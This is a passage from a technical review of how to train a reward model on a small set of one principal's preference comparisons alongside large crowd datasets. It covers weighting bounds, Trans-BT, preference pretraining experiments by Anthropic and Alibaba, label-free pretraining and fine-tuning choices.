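The one-trait calculation has a counterpart for models in general. Blitzer and colleagues gave the first version, and Ben-David and colleagues later developed it in the paper that contains the two theorems on source-trained models. Let $\hat h$ be the model that minimises the weighted training error

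$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h),$$

where the hats mark error rates measured on $n$ comparisons from the principal and $N$ from the crowd. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\begin{aligned}\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le{}& \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + 2(1-\alpha)A\\ &+ 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{N}}\,\sqrt{2d\log(2(n+N+1)) + 2\log(8/\eta)}.\end{aligned}$$

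The first term is the target error of the best model in $H$. The second is the error due to bias. It contains $A$, the sum of half the divergence between the two sets of inputs, an allowance for sampling error, and $\lambda$, the combined error of the best single model for both sets. The last term is the error due to limited data, and it grows with the VC dimension $d$. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the bias term, but it also increases the last term once $\alpha$ exceeds $n/(n+N)$, the weight at which every comparison counts equally.

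To find the weight that minimises this bound, Ben-David and colleagues drop constants and logarithms and write $D = \sqrt d/A$. If $n \ge D^2$, then $\alpha^* = 1$. Otherwise,

$$\alpha^* = \frac{n}{n+N}\left(1 + \frac{N}{\sqrt{D^2(n+N) - nN}}\right).$$

If the crowd and the principal are identical, $A$ is zero, $D$ is infinite, and every comparison gets the same weight. In the paper's example, $d$ is 1,601 and $A$ is 0.715, so $D^2$ is about 3,130, and a principal with more comparisons than that should ignore the crowd, however large it is. For a principal with 2,000 comparisons, $\alpha^*$ is 0.56 with 10,000 crowd comparisons, 0.20 with 100,000 and 0.06 with a million.

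The one-trait formula behaves differently. There, $\alpha^*$ settles at a fixed value as the number of votes grows, and the crowd always gets some weight. The difference comes from the way the errors add up. With unlimited crowd data, the simplified bound is proportional to

$$\alpha\sqrt{d/n} + (1-\alpha)A,$$

which is a straight line in $\alpha$. Its minimum is always at one end, with all the weight on the principal if $\sqrt{d/n} < A$ and all of it on the crowd if $\sqrt{d/n} > A$. The one-trait error adds squares instead, and its minimum lies in between. The cut-off at $D^2$ is therefore a feature of the bound, and passing it doesn't prove that crowd data is useless. When De Silva and colleagues searched for the best weight in image classification, it was very close to 1 for dissimilar data but never exactly 1. They also calculated the bound for a simple example whose true error they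 knew. It was far too high, and it missed the initial fall in error from adding a little outside data.

The formula has worked fairly well in practice. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on a mix of clothing reviews and reviews of other products, and the weight that minimised a simplified version of the bound also gave a low test error. As the theory predicts, the best weight on the clothing reviews rose as more of them were available.

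That simplified version leaves out $\lambda$, which could be disastrous for preference data. If the forum and the charity judged the same pairs and disagreed on most of them, the measured divergence would still be zero, and the formula would weight every comparison equally. With millions of forum votes, the charity's 2,000 comparisons would have almost no influence. The proof uses $A$ only to bound how far a model's error on the crowd's data can differ from its error on the principal's. When both have judged the same pairs, their disagreement rate, which the audit measures, can replace $A$.

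The VC dimension, $d$, is a further obstacle. The cut-off would be about 8,000 comparisons if a developer trained only a final linear layer with 4,096 inputs and kept $A$ at 0.715. Training all the parameters of a large model would raise $d$ so much that the cut-off would exceed any dataset a principal could collect.

### Choosing among several crowds with Trans-BT

A developer can often draw on more than one crowd. *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi, 2024) describes a method for this, Trans-BT, which works directly with Bradley–Terry scores. It applies to a fixed list of items that people compare repeatedly, such as 13 varieties of cassava. Each item has one score for the preference of interest (the target) and another for each related preference (the sources). The method has three steps.

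The developer **pools** the target comparisons with those from the chosen sources and fits a single set of scores, $\hat u$. Every comparison counts equally, so these scores are precise but biased towards the sources.

**Correction.** The developer then fits the final scores to the target comparisons alone, with a penalty for moving away from the pooled scores:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ L_0(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \hat u\rVert^2.$$

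Here $L_0$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the target comparisons, and the squared penalty is a ridge penalty. With $\rho = 0$ the pooled scores have no influence, and as $\rho$ grows the result approaches them. Hermes and colleagues choose $\rho$ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the target data and checking the predictions on the rest.

The penalty has the same effect as the weight in the one-trait calculation. If $L_0$ is the sum of the losses over $n$ comparisons near even odds, the correction gives the target data a weight of $(n/4)/(n/4+\rho)$. This equals the best weight when $\rho = 1/\delta^2$, which is 25 for a gap of 0.2 and 4 for a gap of 0.5.

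**Source selection.** In practice the developer has to find out which sources are useful before pooling them. Hermes and colleagues adapted a procedure from Tian and Feng (2021), in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. It divides the target data into three parts. For each part, the developer fits one model to the other two parts and a second model to those two parts plus all the data from one source, then measures the loss of both on the part left out. Let $\bar L_0$ and $\bar L_s$ be the average losses without and with source $s$, let $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the three losses without it, and let $n$ be the number of target comparisons. The source is accepted if

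$$\bar L_s - \bar L_0 \le C\,\max\{\hat\sigma,\ 0.01\,n/3\}.$$

Hermes and colleagues set $C = 1$ in their simulations. Splitting one respondent's comparisons across different parts will make the check too optimistic.

For the charity's 2,000 comparisons, each part would hold about 667. Suppose the losses without the forum were 395, 400 and 405, an average of 0.60 per comparison. Then $\hat\sigma$ is 5, the tolerance is 6.67, and the forum would pass even if it raised the loss to 0.609 per comparison. The rule admits mildly harmful sources and relies on the correction to repair the harm. A developer more worried about negative transfer can set $C$ to zero, which admits only sources that reduce the loss.

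The rule can also reject a useful source, because it tests the pooled scores before any correction. A very large crowd with a gap of 0.5 would probably fail, although giving it a small weight would help. Sources with reversed preferences fail too. Hermes and colleagues suggest flipping the labels of each rejected source and testing it again.

### When Trans-BT beats the target-only baseline

Hermes and colleagues prove an error bound for the case in which the developer already knows which sources to use. Suppose there are $M$ items, each pair of items is compared with probability $p$, and each compared pair has $n_0$ comparisons from the target and $n_S$ from the sources. Up to a constant factor, and with a large enough penalty, the largest error in any item's score is at most

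$$d_\infty + \kappa_1^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{Mp\,(n_0+n_S)}}.$$

For the target data alone, the corresponding limit is

$$\kappa_3^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{Mp\,n_0}}.$$

The term $d_\infty$ is the largest difference on any item between the target's true score and the score that unlimited pooled data would give. The factors $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_3$ grow with the range of the pooled and target scores. As in the one-trait case, more source data shrinks the sampling term but does not change $d_\infty$.

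The proven advantage of transfer is a faster rate of improvement as the problem grows. This requires the transfer bound to become negligible relative to the target-only bound, so $d_\infty$ must shrink faster than the target-only bound. If the disagreement stays fixed, this condition fails, but transfer can still help when data is limited. For example, if the two $\kappa$ factors are equal, adding three sources that are each as large as the target dataset halves the sampling term. Ignoring constants, the transfer bound is then lower if $d_\infty$ is less than half of the target-only bound.

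The proof also assumes that the averaged choices of the target and its sources fit a single Bradley–Terry model. The researchers acknowledge that averages of different Bradley–Terry models generally don't fit one, and their simulations did not impose this condition. For each setting, they generated 50 datasets and averaged the error over different numbers of useful sources. The table shows four of the settings. "Close" sources have a squared distance of at most 0.1 from the target's scores, and "loose" ones at most 3.

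| Items, sources, comparisons per source | Useful sources | Target only | Pool everything | Trans-BT, sources selected | Trans-BT, useful sources known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 500 | close | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10, 5, 1,500 | loose | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 20, 20, 500 | close | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 20, 20, 1,500 | close | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The target dataset was the same size as each source. Trans-BT performed best in most settings, but the second row shows negative transfer, since the target-only baseline was better with only ten items to score, 1,500 target comparisons and loosely related sources. In the third row, with 500 comparisons spread over 20 items, selecting sources was barely better than pooling them all, although knowing which sources were useful would have reduced the error by well over a third. Selection is least reliable when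 target data are scarce, which is also when a principal most needs help from the crowd.

Hermes and colleagues then applied the method to eba, a West African food made from cassava flour. Consumers in Cameroon and Nigeria had compared eba made from 13 varieties, giving 1,200 comparisons for overall preference, which was the target, and 1,200 for each of seven attributes, such as colour, taste and firmness. All seven attributes passed the selection rule. After transfer, the variety Sape fell from first place to seventh, while Game Changer rose from fifth to first. The predicted share of comparisons in which Sape beats Game Changer fell from 66% with the target data alone to 40% after transfer.

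No one knows which ranking is right. The researchers do not report how well either one predicts new judgements of overall preference, so the application shows how much related data can change the scores, but not whether the change improved them. In a model of one principal's values, a change of winner is worth checking against new comparisons.

### What carries over to a neural reward model

The experiments on images and film reviews found the same trade-off between bias and variance in neural networks, which have no simple formula for the best weight. There is also some direct evidence for reward models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that weighting preference data from several sources was effective for training specialised reward models on real human preferences in a variety of settings. That method trains on a weighted mixture, whereas preference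 pretraining uses the two datasets in sequence, so the crowd's weight is never an explicit number. It depends on how much crowd data the model is trained on and how far fine-tuning then moves the model. The correction step in Trans-BT is the closest analogy, since it also starts from a crowd-based estimate and limits the distance from it.

Choosing the weight on held-out data carries over as well, because it requires no knowledge of $\delta$, $\lambda$ or the VC dimension. The developer trains with a few different weights and keeps the one with the lowest loss on comparisons from the principal that played no part in training. Jain and colleagues found that this gave nearly optimal weights. They also offer a way to predict the best weight from fewer runs. With $R_T(n)$ for the excess target error after training on $n$ target examples and $R_S(N)$ for the excess target error after training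 on $N$ source examples, they found that roughly

$$R(\alpha) \approx (1-\alpha)^2R_S(\infty) + \Big[(1-\alpha)^2\big(R_S(N)-R_S(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta} + \alpha^2R_T(n)^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited source data, the expression reduces to the one-trait formula. A developer can estimate each quantity by training on target data alone and on source data alone, at several sizes each, then find the $\alpha$ that minimises the expression. The approximation held for film reviews, images and cancer survival data, but Jain and colleagues did not test it on preferences.

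Mixed training also needs some care in how batches, the small groups of examples that a network processes at each step, are put together. If the charity's 2,000 comparisons are mixed at random with five million votes, a batch of 64 will include one of the charity's comparisons about once in 40 steps. De Silva and colleagues got better results by reserving half or three quarters of each batch for target examples.

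Trans-BT scores a fixed list of items, so it can correct Sape's score without changing any other variety's, apart from a common shift that keeps the scores centred. A reward model, by contrast, has no separate score to adjust for each response, and it mostly scores responses that no one has compared. Correcting it on one pair changes shared parameters, which changes the scores of many other responses. This lets the model learn about new questions from 2,000 comparisons, but it also means that a correction about length could make the model less thorough where the charity wants detail.

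A single weight is also too crude for a crowd that is right about some traits and wrong about others. In the hypothetical audit, the forum should get a low weight on comparisons where it chose a much longer response and a high weight on the rest. Chen and colleagues' regression method lets an analyst pool all the coefficients except a chosen one. A neural reward model has no coefficient for brevity, so the developer has to change the data or the training procedure instead.

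Known model forms and the guarantees that depend on them are lost too. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines scarce human labels with plentiful ones from biased language models, using a reward that is linear in fixed features. Its method for choosing which pairs to label has a proven advantage when the form of the bias is known. When the method has to learn that form from data, errors in what it learns can reverse the advantage. In experiments on Chatbot Arena data, it still reduced a measure of poor decisions by 29.1% on average against a closely matched alternative, but the proof does not cover this result.

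Even Trans-BT has no guarantee for its selection step. Tian and Feng proved that their original rule finds the useful sources in generalised linear models, but under conditions that a fine-tuned language model does not meet. Developers therefore have to rely on the held-out comparison, which should always include a model trained with no crowd data. Otherwise, a developer can pick the best of several weights and still end up with a model worse than this target-only baseline.

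## Choosing the crowd data and the pretraining objective

Preference pretraining has no explicit weight for the crowd, so the developer has to choose which votes to train on and what the model has to predict from them. A poor choice of either can leave the model worse than one trained without crowd data. The direct evidence comes mainly from two studies, Anthropic's original experiments of 2021 and Alibaba's WorldPM of 2025.

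### Anthropic's original experiments

Askell and colleagues introduced preference pretraining to get more out of small sets of human comparisons. They took language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained each one on forum votes and Wikipedia edits, and then fine-tuned it on one of seven smaller datasets. One contains summaries ranked by paid workers, another tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an event, and five concern moral judgements. They compared the results with those of models fine-tuned without preference pretraining.

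With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on all the crowd data combined clearly raised average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but made no visible difference to smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Pretraining on StackExchange, Reddit or Wikipedia alone also helped, even on tasks that had little in common with the source, which suggests that the models learned something general about good writing and sound answers. But the researchers didn't look for tasks whose labels disagree with forum voters, so the gains are only weak evidence about contested comparisons.

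They left out the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's conduct, because it resembles one of the moral datasets. A developer should check for similar overlap, since crowd data that contains the test questions makes pretraining look more effective than it is.

Another difference is that people wrote both answers in each forum pair, while the charity's drafts are all machine-written. Askell and colleagues replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with one from a language model. Pretraining on these pairs worked better for the two tasks that contain machine-written text, but had no consistent effect on the moral tasks, which people wrote. A model that had only learned to prefer human text would gain nothing from that preference on the charity's drafts.

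### Why the preference loss alone fell short

The Bradley–Terry loss turned out to be a poor pretraining objective by itself. Models pretrained with it beat the baseline when they had very few fine-tuning pairs, then fell behind it as the fine-tuning data grew. Askell and colleagues solved the problem by adding a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

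Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict each token of the better text in the pair. Pretraining on both losses together consistently beat the baseline. Pretraining on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ alone did about as well as no preference pretraining, so the benefit did not come just from training on more forum text.

The researchers suggest that the preference loss alone lets a model rely on trivial features, such as length or how often certain tokens occur, and that predicting the text forces it to learn more about the content. They did not test this explanation directly.

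It is unclear whether current models still need the second loss. Wang and colleagues describe only the Bradley–Terry loss in WorldPM, and their models still benefited from pretraining. They used newer language models and batches of about 10,000 pairs, compared with Anthropic's 512, and either difference could explain the result. Adding the second loss might have improved WorldPM further.

### Good and bad labels instead of rankings

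Askell and colleagues got better results when they turned each ranked pair into two separate judgements. If voters ranked text A above text B, the model had to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". With 500 fine-tuning pairs, accuracy averaged over the fine-tuning tasks was about 5 percentage points higher than with pretraining on the rankings, and with 5,000 pairs it was 2 points higher. The advantage varied a lot between tasks.

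The two kinds of training determine different things. With rankings, the loss depends on $r(A) - r(B)$, so pretraining settles which text outscores the other. With labels, the loss for A depends only on

$$r(\text{GOOD: }A) - r(\text{BAD: }A).$$

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. The model therefore learns to recognise what voters liked, but the loss doesn't determine how A compares with B when neither has a label. Fine-tuning can then set that comparison with less to undo. For the charity, a model pretrained on rankings starts with the long vitamin D draft a point ahead, whereas label training doesn't directly set any gap between the drafts. Some preference for length could still carry over, because the same network scores labelled and unlabelled text.

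This fits the researchers' explanation that a model with a detailed ranking has to "unscramble" it whenever the target ranks things differently.

### The symbol experiment

Askell and colleagues tested that explanation in a setting where they could control exactly how much the source and target disagreed. They used all 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, as symbols and ranked them at random to create the target. Each "text" was one symbol repeated several times, and the text with the higher-ranked symbol was better.

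They made four source rankings by swapping symbols in the target ranking and pretrained a separate model on each. They pretrained a fifth model only on labels, with "good" for the top half of the target ranking and "bad" for the bottom half. They then fine-tuned all five models, and a sixth with no preference pretraining, on comparisons from the target ranking.

| Random swaps | Researchers' description | Pairs in reversed order |
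|---|---|---|
| 10 | weakly scrambled | 2% |
| 40 | moderately scrambled | 7% |
| 160 | strongly scrambled | 23% |
| 640 | very strongly scrambled | 45% |

The last column gives the expected share of reversed pairs, calculated by assuming each swap exchanges two symbols picked at random. After $k$ swaps, the chance that a symbol has moved is about $m = 1 - e^{-2k/676}$. A pair is reversed about a third of the time if one symbol has moved and about half the time if both have, so the expected share is $\tfrac{2}{3}m(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs.

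The more scrambled the source, the more fine-tuning data the model needed, and beyond a certain point pretraining was worse than none. Askell and colleagues don't put a number on this threshold, but since the results worsened steadily with scrambling, the 640-swap ranking, with 45% of pairs reversed, must lie beyond it. Pretraining on a nearly unrelated ranking does harm because the model must first unlearn firm scores that are wrong on almost half of the pairs.

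The model trained on labels did about as well as the one trained on the moderately scrambled ranking, which orders about 93% of all pairs correctly. The labels contain no errors, but they give the order only for pairs with one symbol from each half of the ranking, which make up about half of all pairs. Guessing the order of the rest would give 75% accuracy overall.

The threshold from the symbol experiment can't be applied to the charity, even though the charity disagreed with 25% of forum votes in the hypothetical audit, which is close to the rate for the 160-swap ranking. A model that learns AC beats PQ learns nothing about any other symbol, so it must correct each misplaced symbol separately. Texts share features such as length, so a few dozen comparisons about length could correct thousands of scores. Some of the 25% is also noise from single votes, whereas every reversal in the symbol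 experiment is a real disagreement.

### StackExchange, Reddit and Quora

Wang and colleagues compared three forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 pairs from each. They then measured its accuracy on several public benchmarks for reward models, without fine-tuning.

| Test | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
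| Checkable answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

The first two rows come from the PPE benchmark. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness using labels mainly from GPT-4, and the last two benchmarks mix chat, reasoning and safety. StackExchange came first of the three forums on every test. Its lead over Quora was smallest on the test that uses Chatbot Arena visitors' choices, which is the closest to ordinary people's taste.

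The mathematics-only votes did almost as well as votes from the whole site. A classifier that separates crowd data from target data would have ranked this source much too low, because it would easily distinguish mathematics answers from general chat. The result supports the claim that votes on one topic can teach a model to recognise good answers on others. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that human preferences do not depend on the topic, but the result doesn't show, for example, that mathematicians and patients want the same length of answer.

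Discarding close votes brought no clear benefit. Pairs separated by only one or two votes gave a RewardBench score of 79.9, compared with 85.2 for pairs separated by 11 or more, but on RM-Bench the close pairs scored higher, by 75.2 to 71.1. The researchers also tried removing every pair that one of Alibaba's existing reward models ranked differently from the voters. This improved the Quora results on all benchmarks but helped StackExchange much less. Such a filter has a drawback for a principal with unusual values, because it keeps only the pairs on which the crowd and another developer's model agree. If the charity sides with a minority of voters on some question, the filter may remove the votes the charity would most want to keep.

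### What more votes improve

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. They tracked the loss on 12 test sets during training, and the results varied by type of test.

On adversarial tests, which contain well-written answers with planted errors or answers that miss the question, each doubling of the data reduced the loss by a roughly constant proportion for models of every size. On objective tests, which have checkable answers, only the largest model improved on all of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones. On subjective tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose for models of every size. The judges in these tests were Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4.

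A principal's distinctive values mostly fall in the subjective group. The charity needs a model that notices a wrong dose or an irrelevant paragraph, and millions of votes help with that. But these experiments give no reason to expect more votes to help the model judge how short an answer should be or how openly it should admit doubt.

### How the model uses style

To find out why the subjective tests stalled, Wang and colleagues looked at style. They fitted a new score to the judges' choices,

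$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z,$$

where $D$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses and $Z$ holds the differences in their length and in their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. If adding $Z$ makes the predictions much better, the judges care about style in a way that the reward model's scores don't capture.

Accounting for style made little difference for the trained annotators but a large difference for Arena visitors and GPT-4, and this difference grew with more training. The reward model relied less on style as training went on, while those judges still rewarded it. With style accounted for, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more votes still did not improve results. The researchers suspect that the forum's preferences also conflict with the judges' in ways other than style.

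They also measured how closely the model's predictions followed length, using the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables. For each pair, let $S$ record which response is longer, $G$ which one the voters preferred, and $P$ which one the model scores higher. For any two of these variables,

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}},$$

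where $n_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the first variable is 1 and the second is 0, and a dot means a total over both values. The result is 1 if the two always match and 0 if they are unrelated. If the responses appear in random order, it simplifies to $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of pairs on which the two variables match.

A model can exaggerate the voters' taste. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the votes, so that $\phi(G,S)$ is 0.20. A model with WorldPM's early accuracy (82% on pairs where the longer answer won and 57% on the rest) would pick the longer answer in 66% of all pairs, so $\phi(P,S)$ would be about 0.33. If its accuracy on the second group rose to 73% and its accuracy on the first stayed the same, it would pick the longer answer 60% of the time, matching the voters.

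The real model moved in this direction. It spent most of its training on the pairs in which the shorter answer had won, where accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples. To get those pairs right without getting the others wrong, the model had to find features other than length. Once the model's correlation with length matches the voters', more votes should not lower it further, and the charity has to use its own comparisons to correct the correlation that remains.

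Style control can hide what a principal wants to measure. Wang and colleagues treat a preference for length as a distortion of the test, which makes sense for a general benchmark. But the charity's policy includes brevity, so a test that adjusts for length would no longer show whether the model follows that part of the policy.

The best point to stop training also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues used saved versions of the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, and two automatic benchmarks graded the chosen answers. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask the judge to value concise answers, results improved until the model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which asks only for the best answer from a human perspective, the best version had trained on just 600,000. Later versions chose shorter answers, which suited Arena Hard's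 judge better. A developer should save several versions during pretraining and choose between them using the principal's comparisons.

### What WorldPM added after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on three public preference datasets, with and without preference pretraining. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's style-adjusted accuracy, listing the score without pretraining first. The last two rows are calculated from all 18 reward-model tests.

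| Test | 7K pairs | 100K pairs | 800K pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
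| Subtly flawed answers (RewardBench) | 84.9 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 83.0 | 84.2 → 84.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |
| Mean change, 18 tests | +3.3 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| Tests with a lower score | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Pretraining helped most with the smallest dataset, as it had in Anthropic's experiments. With 800,000 pairs, it lowered scores on seven tests, most by less than 1.5 points. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so size may not explain the whole pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 2.6, 1.2 and 1.3 points on the three datasets, which was less than the larger model gained on the first two and more on the last.

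The percentages Wang and colleagues print beside their results are relative changes, which look larger than differences in points. For example, the 14.08% gain on code with 7,000 pairs is a rise of 8.6 points. Neither model gained as much as 10 points on any of the 18 tests.

These benchmarks measure general quality, such as whether an answer is correct, relevant and safe, rather than agreement with one principal. The choices of Arena visitors come closest to a test of taste, but those visitors are another crowd, and the gain on them was never more than two points. The most relevant result for an organisation comes from Alibaba's own training. Reward models fine-tuned on the company's preference data produced better chat models with WorldPM pretraining than without it. In-house scores rose from 56.6 to 64.5 for code and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing. The results don't separate out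 cases in which the company and the forum disagree.

### Pretraining without preference labels

A developer who distrusts the crowd might pretrain on data that contains no votes at all. In POLAR, a method that Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, describe, the reward model learns to tell whether two texts come from the same language model. One language model writes two continuations of a passage, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another writes a third, $b$. With $a_1$ as a reference, the reward model has to score $a_2$ above $b$:

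$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big).$$

The 7-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 language models and training checkpoints, which took about 160,000 GPU-hours. Only fine-tuning used human judgements. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second above the third.

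Dou and colleagues used the reward models to train a chat model, to see what pretraining contributed. The chat model's average score on 20 benchmarks was 63.2 with pretraining and 60.8 without. But models without pretraining were still competitive on the simpler task of predicting people's preferences. A smaller version with pretraining but no fine-tuning predicted 66.3% of preferences correctly, about the same as a standard measure of text similarity (65.5%). Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 74.0%.

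POLAR also beat a fine-tuned WorldPM model ten times its size by 5.8 points, but only POLAR had learned to use reference answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining without votes. The need for a reference is also a practical obstacle, since a charity that already had an approved answer to each question wouldn't need to choose between drafts. Early tests suggest that references from similar questions may work.

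Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use ordinary web text instead in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage in two. The reward model is trained to score each opening's true continuation above continuations from the other passages in the batch. After training on only 11 million tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points overall on the benchmark RewardBench 2, with gains of 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety.

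These gains are relative to a very weak baseline, a model whose scoring layer was still random. In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a chat model on mathematics problems, and the chat model's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. When they used the same reward model before any web-text training, accuracy still reached 39.9%, so the web text accounts for about 2 of the 15 points. They leave combining their method with human preference data to future work, so its value as a first stage before training on a principal's comparisons is unknown.

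### Whether this avoids the crowd's values

Both methods have a symmetry that forum votes lack. In the web-text method, every continuation is the right answer for its own opening and a wrong answer for the others. Suppose a model simply preferred longer or more confident text, whatever the opening, and scored one continuation $d$ above another. For the two openings together, its loss would be

$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d),$$

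which is lowest when $d = 0$. A general taste of this kind brings no benefit by itself. The same argument applies to POLAR, because each language model is as likely to supply the reference as the contrasting text. On a forum, by contrast, long answers win more often than they lose, so a taste for length reduces the loss.

This advantage is theoretical, and neither study's main experiments test it on length or confidence. Values can also enter by other routes. Fan and colleagues suggest that much of what human preferences teach "may already be latent in large text corpora", and people wrote and selected those texts. The safety gains Fan and colleagues found came from training on mathematics pages, which contain little about refusing dangerous requests. The model probably acquired those preferences in language-model pretraining, and learning to score text made them usable. If so, the method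 brings out values that Christian and colleagues found to differ between model families.

POLAR takes its values largely from the reference. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gives the right answer in one short sentence. Another short correct sentence scores −1.3, a correct answer that spells out the count scores −6.5, and a short wrong answer scores about −9.5. The reward model ranked both correct answers above the wrong one, but it heavily penalized the correct answer written in a different style. That would suit the charity if its own staff wrote the references. But when Dou and colleagues trained chat models, the references came from systems such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the preferences that shaped those systems could pass into the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*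 (2026), a survey, notes more generally that reward signals without human labels may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created.

Pretraining without labels therefore removes the votes as a source of crowd preferences but leaves other sources that are harder to audit. A developer can ask the charity to judge a sample of forum pairs, but 11 million tokens of web pages contain no equivalent list of choices to check.

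### Rules for choosing

The evidence supports some choices much better than others, and almost all of it concerns general quality.

| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a model well above a billion parameters | Both Anthropic and Alibaba found that small models benefited little or learned little | Good; unclear whether 72 billion is better than 7 billion |
| Use StackExchange rather than Reddit or Quora | One comparison on five tests | Fair |
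| Choose a crowd by its agreement with the principal before its topic | Mathematics votes transferred well; scrambled rankings did not | Fair, but indirect |
| Don't collect more votes to settle matters of taste | Three groups of judges and three model sizes | Fair |
| Use good/bad labels if the crowd's ranking may be wrong for the principal | Seven tasks and the symbol experiment, all from one laboratory in 2021 | Fair to weak |
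| Add a text-prediction loss | Anthropic's models needed it; Alibaba's improved without it | Mixed |
| Replace votes with label-free pretraining | No direct comparison on a principal's contested pairs | Weak |

For the charity, this suggests using StackExchange votes, a model with several billion parameters and good/bad labels, since its audit found that it often disagrees with the forum about length. It should first try the text-prediction loss on a smaller run, with a model above a billion parameters so that any benefit can show. If the audit had found disagreement on most topics, rather than mainly on length, the charity would have more reason to try label-free pretraining or skip this stage. In either case, it needs a matched target-only baseline to tell whether the choice helped.

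## Fine-tuning on the principal's comparisons

After preference pretraining, the charity has a model that can usually recognise a good answer but favours long, confident ones. The charity has 2,000 comparisons of its own to correct this bias. How much of the crowd's taste remains depends on which of the model's weights fine-tuning can change, and by how much.

### Which weights to update

The scoring layer multiplies the language model's internal numbers for a prompt and response, its features $e(x,y)$, by a set of weights $v$ and adds up the results:

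$$r(x,y) = v \cdot e(x,y).$$

The kind of fine-tuning that takes the least compute changes only $v$, which has 4,096 weights in a typical model with 8 billion parameters. The charity can then change how much each feature counts, but it can't add new features. If training on the forum votes had produced a single feature for both admitting doubt and lacking knowledge, any $v$ that rewarded honest doubt would also reward ignorance.

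Retraining $v$ can still improve accuracy considerably. In one experiment in *One Adapts to Any*, the public reward model Skywork-Reward predicted 62.6% of annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A new Bradley–Terry scorer, apparently built on the same model's fixed features, reached 67.8% after training on 2,000 comparisons, 100 from each of 20 annotators. The charity has the same number of comparisons, but those annotators were themselves a small crowd, so the result doesn't show how well retraining works for a principal who opposes the crowd.

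A low-rank adapter lets the features change a little. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that $W = W_0 + BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The adapter can change the matrix's output in only eight directions. That may be enough to correct one consistent taste, such as a preference for length, but not dozens of unrelated disagreements.

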